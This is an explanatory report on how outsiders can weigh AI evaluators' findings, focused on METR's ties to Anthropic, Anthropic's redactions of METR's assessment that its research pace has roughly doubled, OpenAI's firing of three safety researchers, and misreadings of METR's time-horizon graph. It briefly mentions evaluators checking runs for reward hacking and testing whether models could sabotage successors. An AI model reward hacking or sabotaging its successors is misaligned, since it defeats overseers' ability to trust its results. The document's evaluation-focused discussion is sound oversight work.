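It is somewhat reassuring that METR has criticised companies it depends on. For example, it concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have published that. Still, the public sees only the criticisms that METR decided to make.

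### Why a tie weakens good news most

Like limited access, ties to a company are a stronger reason to doubt an evaluator's favorable findings than its unfavorable ones. Suppose 70% of models meet some safety requirement. A strict evaluator passes 90% of the models that meet it and 10% of those that don't. A friendly evaluator passes 95% of the models that meet it and 50% of those that don't.

| | Strict evaluator | Friendly evaluator |
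|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model meets the requirement after a pass | 95% | 82% |
| Chance that a model falls short after a fail | 79% | 81% |

A pass from the strict evaluator lowers the chance that Model X falls short from 30% to about 5%, while a pass from the friendly evaluator lowers it only to 18%. A fail is about equally informative from either, though slightly more so from the friendly evaluator, which would have passed Model X if it could.

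This is why it makes little sense to ask whether METR's ties disqualify it in general. Its friendships with Anthropic's staff are a reason to look for a second opinion when it praises Anthropic, but not when it criticises the company. Ties to a competitor would be a reason for caution about its criticism of Anthropic rather than its praise.

### Which ties should worry a reader most

There is little evidence about AI evaluators, so this ranking is based partly on the studies from other fields and partly on how directly each tie could change what a reader sees.

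1. **The company can block or rewrite the report.** This needs no bias in the evaluator at all, because the company can act on its own interests. Anthropic had the right to veto the October 2026 review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published under terms agreed before its current arrangement. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusion changed. A reader can know this only because the review appeared.
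2. **The company chooses the evaluator and pays the fee.** Gujarat shows how badly this can go, even with a regulator reading the reports. It is worse still if any payment depends on the result.
3. **Someone doing the work is negotiating for a job at the company, or they or their partner own its shares.** The gain is personal and may be large. The evaluator can also easily avoid it by giving the work to someone else, so an evaluator that doesn't do so should explain why.
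4. **The evaluator depends on the company for future access or free computing.** METR's own account shows that this influences decisions. It ranks below a job offer because the evaluator as a whole bears the loss, and because an evaluator known for leniency would lose its donors and its reputation. But it affects almost everyone who does this kind of work.
5. **A large share of the evaluator's money comes from the company's employees or investors.** The size of the share matters, as does whether the donors can attach conditions. Unrestricted gifts from many people are less worrying than one grant that the evaluator couldn't survive without.
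6. **Staff used to work for the company.** This tie usually fades with time, and it often brings knowledge that makes the evaluation better. It should move up the list if the person worked on the very model or safeguard under review, or kept their shares.
7. **Staff have friends at the company, share an office with its employees or belong to the same movement.** These ties probably do affect judgement, but there is little evidence of how much, and they are so common that they barely help a reader choose between evaluators. Their larger effect may be to give the whole field the same assumptions.

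Where a marriage belongs on this list depends on the spouse's connection to the company. The tie is close to a personal financial interest if the spouse owns shares in the company or helps run it, and closer to a friendship if the spouse only works in the same field.

### Where to find them

Readers can look for ties in the evaluator's report first, but a report that mentions none is weak evidence that none exist. In 2025 *Audit Cards* found that most evaluation reports left out the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. If the report includes an AEF-1 checklist, the notes are worth reading as well as the yes-or-no answers, since METR mentioned the job talks in its disclosures but not in its answer about employment. METR also puts a statement about the company's power to veto or redact near the top of its reviews.

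Evaluators usually publish their funding and conflict-of-interest policies on their websites, under "About", "Governance" or "Independence". American charities also file public tax returns, known as Form 990, which show total income and the pay of senior staff. The public version normally leaves out donors' names. Donors are often easier to find through funders' records, because private foundations have to list the grants they make and many large funders publish searchable grant databases.

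To check for staff ties, a reader can look up the career histories of the people named on the evaluation and see whether they appear in the contributor lists of the developer's model reports. Bak-Coleman found the former OpenAI consultant this way. Public records rarely show pending job offers or the value of free tokens, so a journalist has to ask about them. A useful question is whether anyone who worked on the assessment has discussed a job with the company in the past year and, if so, what they worked on.

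## What a finding is worth when the evidence is withheld

Even an evaluator with no ties to a company may have to ask readers to take its word. On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But it said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

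If the conclusion is right, the consequences are serious, because AI models that do more and more of the work of building their successors could make each generation arrive faster than the last. This process is known as recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment led many people to expect it sooner.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

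METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It also read employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself.

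METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even the low end would be a large speed-up. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks. Other assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

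When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was. But the scores of the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

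METR then weighed the index alongside everything else it had seen, and most of the team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. METR would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. That range is a loose statement of what METR would find believable, though Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but it is much less sure about AI's share. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on that share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

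The news coverage left out much of this. An Associated Press summary, carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago." It omitted the word "likely" and the restriction to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. AI research also involves choosing which experiment to run next, which is much harder to grade.

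A careless reporter could have found an even bigger number. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted by emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the October average was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

### What Anthropic removed

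Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and used it to remove confidential details that it said could help its competitors move faster. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk and say when a finding depended significantly on redacted information.

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The report describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in that table or at the relevant place in the text. For example, a table for a hypothetical Model X might list "time needed to run an experiment" as important evidence that the evaluator couldn't discuss. A reader would learn roughly what was missing, but not whether experiments had become faster or by how much. METR warns that some of its redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

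Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier work. METR's GPT-5 evaluation left out some details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from reasoning traces and some context about an interim report, but METR's Lucas Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. METR stated in its Frontier Risk Report that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report. In November METR had seen far more of what Anthropic considers secret, so there was much more to remove.

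Redacting evidence for readers is less harmful than withholding it from the evaluator. METR saw the redacted evidence before reaching its verdict, so the redactions can mislead readers without affecting that verdict. If Anthropic had withheld a data set from METR, the verdict itself could be wrong. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

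Readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Another honest, competent team could have seen the same material and reached a different figure.

### Which parts a reader can check

The assessment makes several claims, and readers have to take some of them on trust much more than others.

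| Claim | What a reader has to trust | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models | Scores for released models, against other people's benchmark results |
| Progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast | METR's judgement, based partly on evidence that Anthropic removed | Whether the published evidence is consistent with it |
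| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | METR's guess, and the internal data and interviews behind it | Very little |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic removed | Nothing yet, though next year's models will test it |

The unreleased models matter a lot to the first claim. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal scores make that argument much harder to sustain, but they come from Anthropic, and outsiders may never be able to check them unless the company later releases the same models.

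The hidden evidence may matter less for estimating the speed of progress than the redactions suggest. The published index supports anything from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, while METR, which has seen all the evidence, would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. These ranges measure different things, but they are close enough that a reader who ignored the hidden evidence would be about as uncertain as METR. The hidden evidence matters much more for judging why progress has sped up and whether it will continue. A reporter could therefore quote "about twice as fast" with the range, and present the 80% and the lack of bottlenecks as METR's opinion.

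Anthropic has said that it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This is weak confirmation, because both organisations are interpreting the same internal data.

### What METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows

The same day it published the assessment, METR released its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that month that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version that METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

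METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two," was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public version could not tell whether the figure was close to 2 or much lower, such as 1.2.

This is good evidence that access was useful and that METR will contradict its host in public. It is weaker evidence that METR would publish something much more damaging. The disagreement was over how to describe a number that both sides put near 2, and Anthropic did not block the criticism. On the more important question, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low.

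In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR reviewed the report and objected to the survey's small sample and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Outsiders could check at least some of this other evidence.

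METR twice criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would do this if the company had reached the right conclusion by sloppy argument, but so might an evaluator that wanted to look tough and still be invited back. Readers of the February report could use the other evidence to judge which was more likely, but they have much less to go on for the August one.

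Disagreement with the company doesn't show that the evaluator is right, either, since an alarmist would also disagree with a company that played down its progress. It also isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A high figure might impress investors, and it supports the case its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for slowing the industry down. A low figure would help keep the company below its own warning threshold. A sceptical reader therefore can't correct for Anthropic's influence by moving the estimate up or down.

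### Whether the secrecy is justified

Even people who care only about safety have reason to take Anthropic's argument for the redactions seriously. The evidence METR saw included measures of different stages of training, the computing power spent on each, and forecasts for a future model. A competitor could use these details to decide where to invest. Anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast has a reason not to want every developer to learn how Anthropic sped up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made this argument on X and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

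Security is another reason to limit who holds the evidence, because each extra organisation that stores a developer's secrets gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March. In May it saw attackers probe its systems and try, but fail, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near-misses. However, Anthropic referred to competitors, not security, when it explained its November redactions.

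An argument about competitors applies both to dangerous information and to information that is merely valuable to Anthropic, which benefits from keeping either secret. An outsider who can't see the redacted passages can't tell how much of each they contain. The argument also seems stronger for withholding methods than for withholding results. A rival that learned how Anthropic reorganised its training could copy the change, but one that learned only that some internal measure had doubled would still have to work out how Anthropic did it.

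Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had made the opposite case in September. She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she thinks they should be able to read a report and form their own view on hard scientific questions, rather than having to trust the evaluators' judgement. Published reports let other scientists tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one, which would be very hard if evaluators gave only high-level verdicts.

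Cotra also sees a benefit in competitors reading the evidence. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public reports. She and Anthropic mostly have different information in mind, since a good method of monitoring models is worth spreading but a faster way of training them may not be. A report on how AI is changing a company's research could easily contain both.

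Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came close to her ideal. METR left out its prompts and code but published an appendix on its methods, and she believed a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. The November assessment fell well short of that, and METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." Anthropic had said in October, when it announced closer access for METR, that evaluators would "share evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk, but the November assessment mostly gave readers the conclusions.

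### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can also show outsiders what a company has not published, but they can risk their jobs by doing so. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relays a Wall Street Journal report from around 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety team members accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, which METR also investigated.

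OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that an internal investigation had confirmed that the three researchers violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company called their conduct a significant breach of trust.

The researchers answered the allegations in a public letter. They accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also said working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* reports.

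Both accounts could be partly true. A company can ask its staff to work with an evaluator and still forbid them to hand over a particular document. To judge the dismissals fairly, an outsider would need to see what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed and what their managers had told them.

Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. That could weaken the assessments OpenAI began in November, since some of them depend on conversations with staff. Having a written rule on what employees may share with an approved evaluator, and letting the evaluator publish that rule, would reduce the problem and make a future dispute of this kind much easier for outsiders to judge.

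### Ways to make a hidden finding easier to trust

METR already uses the easiest remedy, which is to tell readers that something is missing and whether it matters. An evaluator could go further and state each conclusion twice, once based on all the evidence and once based only on what it can publish. For example, an evaluator of Model X's developer might estimate a speed-up of 1.5 from the public evidence and 2 from everything it saw. Readers would then know how much of the finding depended on evidence they couldn't see, and the developer would have revealed very little.

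METR found the evidence very open to interpretation, so a second evaluator working independently from the same material would be especially useful, like the technicians who repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. Readers would have good reason to trust METR's judgement if the second team arrived at 1.8, and good reason to doubt it if the team arrived at 1.2. Publishing either number would not reveal a trade secret. The second team should also select some records itself or rerun some of the benchmarks on the unreleased models, in case Anthropic's data are wrong.

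Anthropic can arrange this. It already works with evaluators other than METR, and said in October that it was in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

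Delayed publication would suit evidence that loses its commercial value quickly. An unreleased model's scores are probably worth much less to competitors once its successor is on sale, which happens sooner when the field moves faster. After publication, historians and critics could check whether METR had judged well, which would give it the kind of track record Goldman thought most useful to a novice. But Brinsa objects that if models are helping to build their successors, oversight has to happen before disclosure. Delayed evidence does little for a legislator who has to decide before it is published.

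Officials could see everything immediately, in confidence. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally oblige it to produce the full assessment. A public body without such powers depends on the company's cooperation. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

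Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has since written to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted assessment. He sent the request on 27 November and set a deadline of 4 December, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline, in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The letter gives no date for releasing any of the information.

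Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. He said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, because competitors would learn far less from a document that a few MPs read in confidence than from one that METR posts on its website. A committee can still leak, and its members would probably need expert help with evidence that METR's own specialists found ambiguous.

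## Whether outsiders can judge a field whose know-how sits in a few organisations

A parliamentary committee that obtained METR's full assessment of Anthropic would need someone to explain it, and most of the obvious people to ask work at METR, a similar evaluator or an AI company. These people know things about evaluations that reports rarely include. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without putting it into words, such as a feel for when a model has failed only because its tools broke. The rest could often be written down in a paragraph, but nobody had the time, a reason or permission to do it.

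### What insiders know that readers don't

METR's work on time horizons is a good example of this because METR has published so much about its methods. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

Insiders know how hard they pushed a model to perform well, which readers can't see from a graph of the results. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix anything that makes the model fail for irrelevant reasons. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set. They check whether it had enough tokens, and several people review any run that looks like reward hacking. These judgements can change the result a lot, as when reviewers cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from 13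 hours to 6.

Insiders also learn first which tests are broken. METR removed some flawed tasks when it revised its tests in January 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post by an outside reader. Until then, outsiders had been analysing results that included those tasks.

Results can also be missing. METR warns that its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes an estimate once a model is public and METR is confident in the number. In mid-2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without an estimate. A reader couldn't tell whether METR had skipped a model, hadn't finished evaluating it, or had a number it didn't trust.

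Insiders also know which published numbers their colleagues discount. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared on METR's graph at about 12 hours, well above the earlier trend. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that readers had to hover over the dot to see that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Cotra (2026) explained why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. With so few tasks left that the model couldn't do, METR could hardly tell where the model's limit was. These warnings were all public, but someone who saw only a screenshot of the graph would have missed them.

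### How the knowledge stays inside

Confidentiality agreements can keep evidence from an evaluator's own staff. The day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She noted that she had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted report, so she had no more access to the redacted evidence than any other reader.

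Unpublished tests have a similar effect. Of the 228 tasks behind the time-horizon graph, 34 are public. In a March research note, METR (2026) recalculated the results without those 34, and Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. A drop like that could mean the model had been trained on the public tasks. METR asked Anthropic, which said it hadn't trained on them, and METR concluded that the model was probably good at a handful of them. An outsider with the published scores could find the same gap, but couldn't read the private tasks to see how they differed from the public ones.

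The work is also expensive. Measuring one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one or two weeks. METR also hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks so that it can time them. Few university departments could afford to do this for every new model.

Much of the rest passes between people who already know one another. METR shares a building with some AI company employees, and evaluators read one another's drafts. Cotra's November post thanks four people for discussion or comments. This is normal and probably improved the post, but their opinions and Cotra's are no longer entirely independent. Companies seem to share less. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's AI red team, said at the 2024 workshop on outside evaluation that she hoped industry researchers would tell one another more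 about their techniques.

There doesn't seem to be a census of people who can do this work, but the available counts are small. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, and METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI have six people each. METR's November update on public models, by Kinniment and colleagues, had eleven contributors, two of whom, Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes, had also co-written the October review of Anthropic's risk report. The British government counted 524 AI assurance companies, but the count covers checks on all kinds of AI, and few of those firms are likely to have examined a leading company's training run.

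### Competence or groupthink

The know-how may be concentrated simply because the work is new. Nobody had tried to measure whether a model could sabotage its successor until a few years ago, so the only people who know how are the few who have done it. They learned in the same places because that was where the models were. On this view, a newcomer who distrusts them for knowing one another will end up listening to people who know less.

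This concentration of know-how may also make agreement within the field weak evidence. People who trained together, use the same data and read one another's drafts can easily make the same mistake. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, they would agree whether they were right or wrong.

Counting the experts who agree can mislead a reader if those experts share the same errors. Suppose there is an even chance that Model X has some dangerous ability, and that an evaluator will report it 80% of the time if it exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. One positive finding raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, from an equally good evaluator whose errors are independent of the first's, raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second evaluator repeats the first one's errors, as when a laboratory reuses a developer's questions and grader, its finding adds nothing and the probability stays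 at 80%.

Usually the reader doesn't know how independent the evaluators are. Suppose it is equally likely that they all rely on one source and always agree, or that they work separately. If two out of two report a danger, the reader can be 86% confident that it is real, but if ten out of ten do, only 82%. Confidence falls because ten separate evaluators who each miss one danger in five would all report a real danger only about 11% of the time, so when all ten agree, they are probably repeating one source.

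Many people believe the claim that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, but most of them rely on METR's reading of one company's data. Mowshowitz points out that the finding also fits what OpenAI has been saying, and OpenAI is at least a separate source, though not a disinterested one. Asking where each person got the number is more useful than counting the people who repeat it.

### The time-horizon graph

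The New York Times has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire", largely because of one graph that plots models' time horizons against their release dates. Politicians, investors and campaigners have all used the graph, which is easy to misread.

METR asks skilled people to complete each task as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a single very slow attempt affects less. The models then try the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

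chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon and β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50% whatever β is. If Model X has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, it should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR corrects the most common misreadings of its graph, both on its web page and in a January 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, one of the graph's main creators.

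| What people take the graph to mean | What METR measured |
|---|---|
| A model with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours | It succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours, and usually finishes much faster than the person |
| A model has an even chance at every task as long as its horizon | On tasks near its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third, and varied on the rest |
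| The horizon applies to any office work | The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter |
| An eight-hour horizon means a model can do an employee's daily work | The comparison is with a new hire or freelancer who lacks background knowledge, on a tidy task that a program can mark |
| The model with the higher dot is better | Claude Opus 4.5 was at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 95% range ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |

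Other problems are hard to guess without having worked with the data. For example, a model can get a shorter horizon by doing better on the tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened its curve and pushed the 50% point further out. When METR counted the model as passing every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Equal steps on the graph don't represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for tasks longer than that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The paper also reports that 29% of the tasks lack usable human timings,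 so METR relies on an expert's estimate instead. METR thinks most of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

Extrapolation causes the largest errors. A course page called *AI Doubling Rate* starts from a horizon of 5 hours in late 2025, doubles it every seven months and reaches 1,280 hours, or eight months of work, in July 2030. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours when it wrote its March note. Kwa calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because teams do most projects of that length, while METR's tasks are for one person.

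*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence against using the graph to predict how much of a company's research AI can take over, but much weaker evidence against the measurements themselves, because METR had already warned that its tasks were cleaner than real work and that horizons differ enormously between fields.

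### How METR has revised the graph

METR has changed the graph several times since its release in March 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) added longer tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Changing the test, without adding any new models, therefore raised the implied growth over a year from about 10-fold to about 17-fold.

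In a February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that its enlarged set of tasks was already nearly saturated. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had flattened all the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The current version dates from 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

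The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of fast AI timelines, welcomed the more creative tests. But these tests make outsiders more dependent on METR. A computer can check whether a program runs, but METR's staff decided whether an evaluation was useful, and another evaluator's staff might have been more lenient.

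Newsroom America even gets the history of METR's graph wrong. It reports that the original version showed horizons doubling every four months, but METR's original headline figure was about seven months. The faster rate came from later models.

### What has helped outsiders so far

The best evidence that outsiders can judge this field is what they did with METR's published data. *How to game the METR plot* used METR's list of task lengths to show that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models made their progress in 2025. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian built a model that was better than METR's method at predicting results left out of the fitting. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the graph with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by at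 most 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28–47%.

These critics worked without access to a company and got stuck only when they needed unpublished data. ErnestScribbler suspected that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time, and had to ask METR for the data to check. This suggests that, at least on statistical questions, evaluators' main advantage is access to data rather than ability. Experience probably matters more for questions such as whether someone elicited a model properly.

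These reanalyses are also only partly independent of METR. They can reveal a mistake in its statistics, but if its tasks are unrepresentative, all of them have the same problem. A study by a separate team with its own tasks and timings would be a much stronger check.

**Published corrections** also helped. In a March note, METR tried about a dozen ways to fit the curves and found that giving every model the same β gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this and used it as their starting point. If METR had kept its doubts private, Nguyen and Fithian would have had to discover this themselves.

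Outsiders could learn more from transcripts than from scores, since a table of passes and failures doesn't show why a model failed. Someone reading a full transcript might notice that the model ran out of tokens or misunderstood an instruction. But evaluators can publish only some transcripts, because others could reveal private tasks. Free software such as Inspect, Singapore's Moonshot and Microsoft's PyRIT makes tests cheaper to run, but a beginner can't learn from it when to distrust the result.

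The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide partly for new evaluators. The guide asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected. If they published these records, anyone could learn much of what they know about elicitation. But the guide mostly leaves out tests of AI agents, such as METR's, and it offers no evidence that evaluators who follow it do better work.

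Evidence that training works is hard to find, too. Rumman Chowdhury called for a talent pipeline at the 2024 workshop, and wanted lawyers and auditors involved as well as AI specialists. General readers have explainers such as Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), which also raises doubts about the science and the field's independence. A fair test of a guide would give journalists or legislative staff old evaluation claims, some with faults that experts have since found, and check whether those who had read the guide caught more of the faults. Without such tests, a course could easily make people more confident but no more accurate. For example, the quiz on the *AI Doubling Rate* page asks students how often the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles. A student who learns "every seven months" has the long-run figure, but may not know that recent models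 have improved about twice as fast or that each measurement is very uncertain.

People from other disciplines and countries can help because they are likely to make different mistakes. The Network's members include institutes in Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, which could test models in languages and settings that Californian evaluators know poorly. But if the members all run the same benchmarks on the same software, they could still all make the same mistake.

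### Using a track record

A newcomer can check an evaluator's record without understanding its methods, if the evaluator has made claims clear enough to be proved wrong. The check should cover all of these claims, including those the evaluator no longer mentions.

METR's extrapolation of its own graph is one such claim. In March 2025 it estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, which implied that models would reach 167 hours, a month of work, in 2030. At that rate, horizons should have grown about 2.4-fold over the next nine months, but they grew about sixfold. If the latest reported pace continued, models would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027. Kwa thinks the original paper did well on the long-run trend. The later reanalyses support its account of the past, but its forecast has been much too slow.

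Individual forecasters can be harder to score. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. By March she thought this was far too low and guessed over 100 hours. The working-week horizon reported in November is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. But METR has changed its tasks since then, companies have released newer models, and the year isn't over, so neither forecast has been clearly confirmed or refuted. Cotra did publish why she changed her mind, which many forecasters don't.

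If an evaluator gives probabilities, a reader can grade them with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. An evaluator who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% will average 0.25, so an evaluator should average less than that. A few claims aren't enough to judge by, because someone tossing a coin would get at least 8 out of 10 yes-or-no calls right about one time in 18.

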